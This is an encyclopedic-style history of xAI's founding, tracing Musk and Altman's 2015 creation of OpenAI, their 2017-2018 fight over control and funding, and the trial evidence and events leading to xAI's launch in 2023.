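# xAI's founding as a reaction to OpenAI

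## OpenAI, xAI and the question of what would have happened otherwise

xAI is an American artificial-intelligence company that Elon Musk, who also heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded in March 2023. It develops Grok, a family of language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text of their own), and the chatbot that runs on them. In December 2015 Musk and Sam Altman, then the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had co-founded OpenAI with a group of engineers and researchers, as a nonprofit that was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after a dispute over control. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the present AI boom, and about three months later Musk had a rival company.

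One of OpenAI's founders started xAI, so the company seems to offer rare evidence of how AI might have developed without OpenAI. The strength of that evidence depends on how much OpenAI shaped xAI.

### Why Altman and Musk founded OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, the researchers would earn start-up-like pay if the work succeeded, and the project would support regulation. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". The emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

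Altman did not explain in the email why he thought AI could not be stopped, or what was wrong with Google. In a second email, on 24 June, he described in more detail the lab he wanted instead. It would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the project: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was not obvious. Musk replied that he agreed "on all".

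In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London lab whose declared aim was to build general AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later agreed under questioning that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015. Musk feared a monopoly over AI as much as he feared the technology malfunctioning. In a February 2016 email, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and attributed to it a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". PC Gamer quoted both the email and Nadella's testimony in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

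*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023), describes a small dinner in Palo Alto where Musk and Altman discussed whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or with many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer because the systems could check one another, and this was Musk's reason for publishing OpenAI's code. He gave a blunter version when he testified in 2026, describing the opposite of Google as "an open-source nonprofit", according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

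OpenAI's commitment to openness was weaker in private. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, a former Google scientist and OpenAI's research director, answered that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

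In its announcement on 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it would be free of any need to make a financial return, and that AI should be an extension of individual human wills, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015) posted the press release the same day, in *OpenAI Announced*, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In that version, the sentence about AI ends "as is possible safely".

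OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges when it launched in 2015. Musk had pushed for that figure three weeks earlier, because the $100 million being discussed would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not. Fortune (2015) reported at the launch that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money over the next few years. Tax filings show that it had received $133 million by 2021, including at least $38 million from Musk.

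### Musk and AI before December 2015

By then Musk had been interested in the subject for about three years. At a conference in 2012 he met Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, and invited him to the SpaceX factory. Over lunch, Musk explained that a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness if civilization collapsed on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. According to Isaacson, Musk fell silent for almost a minute, and soon put $5 million into DeepMind as a way to monitor it. Hassabis himself spoke to Isaacson, so Musk is not the only witness to this part of the story. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, gives much the same account. It adds that the investment broke Musk's informal rule against putting money into companies he did not run.

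At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google meant to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to finance a rival bid, and they spent an hour on a video call with Hassabis from an upstairs closet at a Los Angeles party. According to Isaacson, Musk told Hassabis that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, must not control the direction of AI. Business Insider reported that the bid never reached DeepMind's board, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Business Insider gives the price as $500 million, while Metz and colleagues put Google's offer at $650 million.

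He also warned the public. By the spring of 2015 he had said that with AI "we're summoning the demon", and on television and social media he had called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a phrase Metz (2018) later repeated in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. That May, BetaNews' *Elon Musk is afraid Larry Page might end up destroying the world* (2015) relayed a dinner conversation from Ashlee Vance's new biography, in which Musk worried that Page might be building a fleet of robots capable of destroying mankind. The mention of robots is Vance's paraphrase of Musk, whom he quotes as saying "I'm really worried about this". The account comes from Musk alone, but it was published before OpenAI existed and long before he had a lawsuit to win, so it is better evidence of his state of mind than anything he said in court. He also backed his worry with money. SuperSummary's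 *Life 3.0*, a study guide to a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, mentions a large donation from Musk to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, where Musk was an adviser.

The quarrel with Page is the best-known episode and the hardest to put a date on. The two friends argued at one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley about whether machines might replace humanity. Page thought this would just be the next stage of evolution, and called Musk a "specieist", someone biased in favour of his own species. Isaacson places the argument in 2013. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two guests at the party, place it in July 2015. Musk and Page may have had the same argument twice.

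In April 2026, Musk told a jury in federal court in Oakland, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The emails cast doubt on this account. If the insult dates from July 2015, it came after Altman had proposed the lab in May and Musk had agreed to its mission and governance in June. If it dates from 2013, it may well have made Musk receptive, but the proposal still came from Altman, for reasons unrelated to the insult.

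Another of Musk's grievances has a similar problem. After buying DeepMind, Google convened a safety council for it, which met at SpaceX and included Musk. Isaacson writes that Musk found the council worthless and so began holding his own dinners on how to counter Google. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the meeting, date it to 14 August 2015, eleven weeks after Altman's first email. Musk had long distrusted Google, but he and Isaacson seem to have put together this account of cause and effect later.

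Some steps in this history rest only on Musk's word. One is his meeting with President Obama in May 2015, at which he says he urged regulation and concluded that Obama understood the problem but would do nothing about it. Isaacson quotes only Musk on what was said there, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) treats the meeting as a claim. Another is the reason his friendship with Page ended. Musk testified in September 2025 that Page stopped speaking to him because he had hired Sutskever away from Google, and Fortune (2023) had taken the same explanation from Isaacson's biography. But Metz and colleagues report that the two men stopped speaking soon after the summer party, months before Sutskever gave his final answer on 11 December. There was certainly a fight over staff, since Altman wrote to Musk that day that DeepMind was about to make everyone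 at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", but only Musk has said that it ended the friendship.

### xAI's corporate history

The company has changed owners once and names twice since 2023. Its first name, xAI, serves here for all periods.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Musk incorporates the company in Nevada |
| 12 July 2023 | Musk announces xAI to the public |
| 4 November 2023 | xAI unveils the first Grok |
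| 28 March 2025 | xAI merges with X, formerly Twitter, in a share deal that values xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI at a valuation of $250 billion |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX, with xAI inside it, lists on the stock market at $1.77 trillion |
| July 2026 | xAI becomes SpaceXAI |
| October 2026 | SpaceXAI becomes SpaceX Super Intelligence, after President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" |

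### The problem of the missing world

OpenAI began as a safety-motivated lab, meaning a developer of advanced AI whose founders gave reducing AI's dangers as a main reason for building it. The label depends on what the founders said, however the lab later behaves. DeepMind was an earlier example. When Hassabis and his two co-founders started it in 2010, they believed, according to Metz and colleagues, that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. They sold to Google only on condition that no one use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any general AI they built. DeepMind, the lab that Altman and Musk wanted to forestall, was therefore founded on much the same reasoning as OpenAI.

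Metz and colleagues call it a paradox that the people who say they fear AI most are among the most determined to build it. The usual defence, a longer version of Altman's email, is that others would have built the technology anyway, and with less care. This defence combines two claims, and either could be false even if the other is true. Perhaps nobody else would have built it for another ten years, in which case even a careful lab brought the danger forward. Others might also have built it just as soon and just as carefully, in which case the lab's good intentions made no difference.

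Both claims concern a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if OpenAI had not been founded. Nobody can observe this, so the best substitute is a comparator, a firm whose conduct stands in for how others would have behaved without OpenAI.

Suppose a woman opens the only bakery in a village. She says that somebody was bound to open one, and that anyone else would have used cheaper flour. Two years later her former business partner, who left after a row, opens a second bakery across the road and does use cheaper flour. If the villagers use his shop as a comparator for the counterfactual, a village without her bakery, it seems to prove her right. But the comparator is contaminated, because her bakery affected both whether his exists and how he runs it. He opened largely because of her, hired one of her bakers, works from her recipes, and buys cheap flour because he has to undercut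 her prices. Her recipes make his bread better than a stranger's would have been, while the price war makes it worse, so the villagers cannot correct for her influence by simply assuming that a stranger's bread would have been better, or worse, than his. They can learn something from the habits he had before he met her, because if he was already buying cheap flour then, she did not drive him to it.

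xAI looks like a natural comparator for OpenAI. It builds the same kind of product, it has had the money to compete, and it belongs to a man who heard the original argument for OpenAI and accepted it. It is also an obvious candidate for contamination, given that Musk founded it after a quarrel with OpenAI and in the wake of ChatGPT. Even its place among the "others" in the defence is uncertain. Musk told Isaacson in the spring of 2023 that he was starting an AI company because he needed "to focus on making AI safe", and by the definition above that makes xAI a safety-motivated lab too. Three years later he argued in court that the way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it, and then, Axios reported, acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

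This is why Musk's record before OpenAI's founding in December 2015 matters. He was already reluctant to back companies he did not run and determined that Page should not control AI, so OpenAI cannot have caused either attitude. He also already feared the technology, but he got that fear from Hassabis, the head of another safety-motivated lab.

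## How Musk and OpenAI parted, 2017-2018

Musk had a rule against backing ventures he did not run, but he made exceptions for DeepMind and OpenAI. The arrangement with OpenAI lasted about two years. Then the founders decided that OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, and they had to settle who would own and run the company that would raise it.

Much of the evidence consists of emails and texts that one side or the other chose to release. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, marks the messages that OpenAI published on its blog and takes the rest from court documents in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI published the messages in which Musk asks for a majority stake and control, while most of the messages in which his co-founders say they are happy to keep the nonprofit come from the court documents.

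### What general AI would cost

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that 95% of progress in AI came from running big experiments quickly. Large computer clusters had previously let labs run more experiments at once, but could not speed up a single large one. Researchers had recently learned to use hundreds of chips together in one experiment, and Sutskever estimated that a lab now needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and he wanted ten times as many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which labs train AI, within two months. Musk answered that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

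In July Sutskever estimated that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI later defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. His immediate request was to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5-6 million to run over the next year.

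In the blog post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the founders realized in early 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". The emails from that summer support a weaker claim, that the founders expected to need billions eventually. As late as November, Greg Brockman, a co-founder and then chief technology officer, estimated that they could use at most $150 million in 2018.

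Musk agreed early on that the structure might have to change. On 13 July Brockman met him and summarized the conversation for Shivon Zilis, an adviser who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI. Brockman wrote that Musk thought a nonprofit had definitely been right at the start but might no longer be. Musk had doubted it from the beginning, since three weeks before the 2015 launch he had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. On 21 July he sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project.

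On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat the world's best Dota players one-on-one. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," Musk wrote that night. "This is the triggering event." He did not name the step, but the July messages leave little doubt that he meant the for-profit.

### Musk's terms

The founders negotiated for about six weeks. On 28 August Zilis sent Musk a list of seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever had not resolved. They would accept Musk having nearly full control for the first two or three years if he gave the company five to ten hours a week, but they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI once it existed. Musk replied within seven minutes that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company. The memo, which became public through the court case, shows that Musk had heard the co-founders'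 objection to one-man control three weeks before the letter in which they spelled it out.

The talks continued anyway. A text message of 4 September, written by someone other than Musk, describes him as "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50-60% of the equity. The timeline *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes the message to Zilis, but the email compilation attributes it to Brockman.

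In an email to Sutskever on 13 September, Musk proposed that he hold a supermajority of the first investment round and appoint four directors, while Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would have three seats between them. "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly," he wrote. The board would grow to 12 members and probably to 16, at which point he would have a quarter of the votes, the smallest share he was comfortable with.

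OpenAI's heading for this episode, "majority equity, absolute control", overstates these terms, although the company prints the whole email below it. But Musk also proposed that any new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. With four appointees, he could have blocked every new director, so his control would not have shrunk without his consent.

Musk also wanted to be chief executive. The evidence is a letter his co-founders sent him a week later, reminding him that he had said so, which he did not dispute in his replies. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, an account of the 2026 trial testimony, describes the others' counter-offer of equal shares, with perhaps more for whoever invested cash. Zilis counted more than 20 variations on the plan.

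Musk's reasons for wanting control are harder to establish, because the explanations come from the people he later sued. According to AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth*, Brockman testified that Musk had lacked control at his early company Zip2 and had not liked it. Geo News' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonise Mars, helped turn OpenAI 'for profit'* reported that Brockman also told the court that Musk needed $80 billion for a city on Mars and would himself decide when to give up control. Altman recalled that when the founders discussed succession, Musk said that maybe he should pass control to his children (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

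On 15 September 2017 Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's wealth, registered "Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc." on Musk's instructions. The company, which is on the public record, was a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. Musk's lawyers later told the court that he had insisted on an "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes more of the notes from that September call, in which Musk describes moving from the nonprofit to something philanthropic that is also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". (The founders used "B-corp" for a public-benefit corporation, and a C-corp is an ordinary company.) He also said that the nonprofit should continue in some form. The fuller quotation fits Musk's claim to have cared about the mission, but it rules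 out the idea that he wanted OpenAI to remain only a charity.

### The letter of 20 September

Brockman and Sutskever had been close to accepting the proposed structure. On 20 September, the day after they had considered making a final commitment, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter from them both with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Although he had told them he did not want this, the negotiation had convinced them that he did. For instance, they wrote, he hated being a chief executive but insisted on the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", and for the same reason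 they would not build a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

They also did not understand why Altman wanted the chief executive's title so much, since his reasons kept changing, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had kept them from challenging Musk's terms sooner. OpenAI's summary of the letter mentions only the objection to Musk.

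Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He said they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who gave them free money to create a start-up. Within the hour he added that the earlier terms were no longer available.

Brockman told the jury that when the others presented an equity split at a meeting in 2017, Musk said "I decline", stood up and came towards him so fast that Brockman thought Musk was about to hit him. Brockman said Musk then picked up a painting of a Tesla, which Sutskever had made to thank Musk for giving cars to staff, and walked out. NDTV's *OpenAI President Claims Elon Musk Physically Threatened Him* reports that Brockman feared being hit, and Geo News reports that Musk took the painting.

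Musk did stop funding OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury Musk "pulled the plug" on quarterly donations of $5 million in the middle of the talks. OpenAI says LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations in the meantime. Savitt described Musk's decision as bullying, but Musk's email supports a different explanation, that he did not want to pay for a company his co-founders might then take away. Both explanations can be true, because the commitment he demanded from them would also have preserved his chance to control OpenAI.

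Sources disagree on how much Musk gave OpenAI. Musk says he gave $38 million. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*, he paid it between 2016 and 2020, so some of it apparently came after he had left. The Next Web reports $44 million. OpenAI says he gave less than $45 million, while other donors gave more than $90 million. The Republic reports $40 million, mostly through donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor recommends grants), plus four Tesla vehicles. None of these sources reconciles the figures, though gifts in kind may explain part of the gap. All of the totals are a small fraction of the $1 billion in pledges he had pushed for at the launch.

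### Brockman's journal and the charge of deception

Two days after the break, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee not to leave and do something else. She wrote that Altman was also "great" with keeping the nonprofit. According to OpenAI, the guarantee Musk had in mind included two more board seats for him, a promise by Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff. The two considered these terms but never accepted them.

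Brockman's thinking in those weeks is unusually well documented because Musk's lawyers obtained his private journal. They built much of their case on notes dated 6 November 2017, and OpenAI responded by publishing longer passages.

They quoted one line, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", and presented it as a secret plan. The surrounding notes show a real but somewhat flexible preference. In them, Sutskever says that his views are not set in stone and that he could be happy in a nonprofit. Brockman also records Zilis, Musk's go-between, asking how they would ever raise billions as a nonprofit, so she knew that the question was still open.

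Context helps Brockman more with another line he wrote, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they said they were committed and had a B-corp three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers offered this as evidence of concealment. But Musk had demanded a commitment, and in that context the line looks more like a decision not to make a promise they might break.

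A third passage is damaging whether quoted in part or in full. Brockman expected a "very nasty fight" if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit. He wrote that Musk could "correctly" say they had not been honest with him about still wanting one. The lawyers left out the end of that sentence, "just without him", which makes it worse. A few lines earlier, Brockman had written that "the true answer is that we want him out".

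Musk later encouraged them in a meeting to try to raise money for the nonprofit. After that meeting, Brockman wrote in the same notes that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert it without him, which he called "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says that he and Sutskever considered removing Musk from the board but decided against it on moral grounds. Musk then chose to leave, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm without him sixteen months after Brockman wrote the note.

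Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also confronted Brockman with a 2017 entry that reads "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman had already testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)). He answered that the line expressed frustration, not a plan, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*.

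Musk says he deliberately backed a charity. "I could've started it as a for-profit and I specifically chose not to," he testified (Reuters, quoted in The Decoder). He conceded that he knew of early talks about a for-profit, but said Altman had reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Savitt then asked whether he had read a term sheet on the change, which Altman had forwarded to him on 31 August 2017, and Musk said he had not read the "fine print" (Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026)). The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand* reported that he also told the jury he had been "a fool" who provided free funding for a start-up. He had first written almost the same words on 20 September 2017, so he did not invent the grievance for the trial, but he had registered a for-profit version of OpenAI for himself five days before writing them.

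Musk's claim of deception is also weaker for 2018 than for 2017. In March 2018 Zilis wrote to him that Altman was working on an investment with returns capped at 50 times the stake, and in April she added that it would probably involve an unusual subsidiary. A year later Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement of the for-profit arm, and Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

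In 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who eventually dismissed Musk's claims, refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. She called emails about the founders' motives "highly suggestive", but she also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). The documents indicate that his co-founders were not fully frank with him in the autumn of 2017, and that he objected to a for-profit OpenAI mainly when someone else would run it.

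### Tesla and the departure

According to OpenAI, Musk told his co-founders a few weeks after the break that the failure of the for-profit was fortunate because it could never have raised enough money. He now wanted to fold OpenAI into Tesla, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars that would then grow exponentially. Zilis testified that a Tesla board seat for Altman was "on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). The Financial Times' *Elon Musk tried to recruit Sam Altman for role at Tesla* describes the other versions, in which OpenAI would become a Tesla subsidiary or its founders would move to Tesla to lead a new lab. In November, Brockman's first choice was a B-corp with suitable controls. His second was a well-funded nonprofit, which he preferred to Tesla, and his third was quitting to start something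 new.

Looking for other funding, the founders considered an initial coin offering in January 2018, hoping to raise $10 billion by selling newly created digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says that Musk agreed and then changed his mind. On 31 January he wrote that he would not support the offering because it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

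In this email, Musk saw two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI or a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and "perhaps both simultaneously", but OpenAI's timeline summarizes it as a warning that OpenAI would fail unless it merged into Tesla. Musk also asked for more donations and a stronger board at OpenAI. He said he would reduce his involvement to almost nothing if nobody fixed things.

Fourteen hours later, Musk had narrowed the options to one. He had asked for advice from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI whom he had since hired for Tesla. Karpathy replied that DeepMind alone had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs, and that its parent company earned about $20 billion a year. OpenAI could not raise money on that scale, he argued, and by publishing its research it might be helping Google for free. A for-profit OpenAI would have to build a product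 from nothing, which would distract it from research. Tesla already had cars, onboard computers and a supply chain, and if OpenAI's researchers helped it achieve full self-driving in two or three years, the revenue could pay for AI research. Karpathy therefore recommended that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Musk forwarded the advice to Brockman and Sutskever, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was the only path that could "hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small.

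Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff on 20 February 2018. By OpenAI's account, he encouraged them to pursue their own way of raising billions a year and said that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. In his email of 26 December, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", but added that he really hoped he was wrong.

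### Control, money, Google and safety

The emails contain plenty about control, money and Google but very little argument about safety, which is surprising given why Musk had helped to found OpenAI. In the compilation's emails from 2017 and 2018, Musk never complains about how OpenAI handled safety. The safety staff worried that the coin offering could have unintended effects in the future, while Musk's written objection concerned OpenAI's reputation. He replied "Sounds fine" in April 2018 when Altman sent him a draft of OpenAI's charter, which included a promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead.

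Brockman testified that Musk took a harder line in person, telling staff in February 2018 that he would develop AI at Tesla without regard for safety, NDTV reported. Musk's reason was that there was no purpose in it "if the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not". The quoted words could also mean, more mildly, that one lab's caution achieves nothing while its rivals are reckless. On either reading, he was basing his safety standard on the race with Google. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, also confronted Musk about calling its safety team "jackasses". Savitt suggested, in Axios' summary, that Musk's safety concerns sharpened whenever someone else was in charge.

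The one disagreement about danger was over who could be trusted with AGI. Musk wanted a counterweight to Google and thought he should lead it. Sutskever and Brockman agreed about Google but thought that Musk, with the powers he asked for, would be the same kind of threat. They also had objections unrelated to danger. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Brockman told the court Musk did not understand AI and had belittled a researcher so badly that the person almost left the field. That researcher later became a key figure behind ChatGPT.

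### How firm is the evidence that Musk planned a rival?

On this evidence, Musk intended by February 2018 to build a rival to Google under his own control, five years before he founded xAI. OpenAI benefits from this conclusion because it makes his lawsuit look like a competitor's complaint.

Some of the evidence does not depend on OpenAI's word, even where OpenAI published it. Musk wrote the September email about initial control and the February email about Tesla. When he left the board, Zilis, his confidante, asked him by text whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He told her to remain close and friendly and said he would "actively try to remove three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla", with more joining over time (California Insider). In March she wrote to him that Karpathy had three candidates lined up and was drafting an announcement of something like a "full-stack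 AI lab".

Brockman's private notes support the same account. In November 2017, more than six years before Musk sued, he was already worrying about what would happen "if he [Musk] starts the competitor". He might have misjudged Musk's intentions, but he was not preparing a legal defence. In March 2023, also before any lawsuit, Semafor reported a power struggle over Musk's attempted takeover, after speaking to eight people familiar with it. Some of them may have sided with OpenAI.

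Other details come only from Musk's opponents. For example, Brockman testified, according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the trial, that Musk meant to keep the AGI work at Tesla secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it". If true, this would mean that Musk planned to use a listed company for a private purpose, but no released document confirms it.

The phrase "under his own control" also combines two plans, one for a for-profit OpenAI and one for a lab at Tesla. Musk set out his terms for controlling the for-profit in September 2017. Nobody has published comparable terms for the Tesla lab, where his control would have come from running the company. These documents describe an intention to pursue AGI at Tesla, some recruiting and a draft announcement, but no working project.

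Musk wanted to compete with Google. He did not think OpenAI was worth competing with, and by the end of 2018 he thought it had no chance. But his plan already drew a good deal on the lab he was leaving. Sutskever had told him what AGI would cost, Karpathy had left OpenAI for Tesla, and the first people Musk planned to recruit still worked at OpenAI.

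## From ChatGPT to a rival company, 2022-2023

For just over five years after he left OpenAI's board, Musk did not build the rival to Google that he had planned. He had said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, but in 2026 he testified that Tesla was not working on AGI, according to *Law*, Lopatto and Robertson's (2026) running account of the trial. He incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023, fourteen weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The short gap suggests that ChatGPT prompted the decision, but Musk also had other reasons, some of them much older.

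### Musk's complaints before ChatGPT

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns and would pass anything above the cap to the nonprofit. OpenAI offered Musk a stake, which he declined, and he did not object to the new structure, according to the counterclaims OpenAI (2025) filed in his lawsuit. Musk likewise testified that the investments of 2019 and 2021 had not troubled him, because a cap on returns was consistent with a charitable mission, Piedmont Exedra reported.

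In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". According to his testimony, he also told Altman that year that the deal made OpenAI look "hypocritical" and that OpenAI should at least change its name. Altman assured him that OpenAI was keeping to its mission. Musk stopped paying OpenAI's rent in 2020 but did not start a competitor. He later praised Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, with the words "Nice work by OpenAI".

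Musk's tone changed in late 2022, when he learned that Microsoft was going to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. In NPR's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of trying to 'have your cake* (2026), he recalls texting Altman something like "What the hell is going on?", because OpenAI had in effect become a for-profit company worth $20 billion. Jurors saw a text in which he called the investment a "bait and switch", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*. Altman answered, "I agree this feels bad", and offered to let him buy stock, which Musk said "felt like a bribe". The trial reports date the exchange only to late 2022, so it may have come shortly before or after ChatGPT's release.

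Both sides had legal reasons to describe the earlier years as calm. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had accepted the for-profit arm, and Musk had to show that he had not sued too late. In Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*, he compares his suspicions in 2018 and 2022 to thinking that someone might steal your car, as opposed to finding it gone. But his behavior at the time also fits that description. He praised Copilot, and whatever he felt about OpenAI between 2019 and 2022, he did not start a lab to compete with it.

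### From November 2022 to July 2023

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. In February 2023 the press reported that he was setting up an AI research lab with Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, in a leading role. The Decoder (2023) collected these reports in an article updated until July. The article also describes Musk's complaint that OpenAI's chatbots were "too woke" and his call in mid-February for a "TruthGPT".

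That month Musk posted on Twitter that he had meant OpenAI to be an open-source nonprofit and a counterweight to Google, but that it had become a closed-source, profit-maximizing company effectively controlled by Microsoft. "Not what I intended at all," he wrote. According to Isaacson's biography, Musk told Altman around the same time to meet him at Twitter and bring OpenAI's founding documents. At the meeting, he challenged Altman to explain how a nonprofit funded by donations could legally become a business. Musk was already recruiting for his own AI company by then.

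On 9 March Musk and his wealth manager, Birchall, incorporated X.AI in Nevada as a public-benefit corporation. Musk was its only director, and it could issue 100 million shares. Five days later OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model yet. Later that month Musk signed an open letter asking developers to pause training anything more powerful.

According to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023), the Financial Times reported in April that Musk was talking to investors in Tesla and SpaceX about funding an AI start-up and had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for it. When the Wall Street Journal revealed in mid-April that X.AI existed, Altman tweeted "concerning". A few days later, Musk told Fox News that he was working on TruthGPT, a chatbot that would seek "maximum truth" and try to understand the universe. He presented it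 as a third option alongside OpenAI with Microsoft and Google with DeepMind, and hoped it would do "more good than bad".

OpenAI's pleading alleges that a few weeks after the pause letter, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI, supposedly to check that Microsoft was not taking advantage of it. When OpenAI tried to restrict how Musk could use the documents, it says, the lawyer told it that it would "regret this conversation". OpenAI says that Musk was "building a competitor in secret" at the time and announced it only in July. The claim of secrecy is partly wrong, because by the third week of April Musk had described the project on national television and Altman had tweeted about the company. If the lawyer called before then, OpenAI may well not have known that Musk was building a competitor.

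xAI opened its website on 12 July. It listed twelve men, including Musk, and most of them had worked at Google or DeepMind. Two days later the team answered questions in a public audio event on Twitter Spaces. An attendee asked whether xAI saw itself as competition to OpenAI and to Google's chatbot Bard. "Yeah, I think we're competition. We're definitely competition," Musk said, according to Hawley, in *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*.

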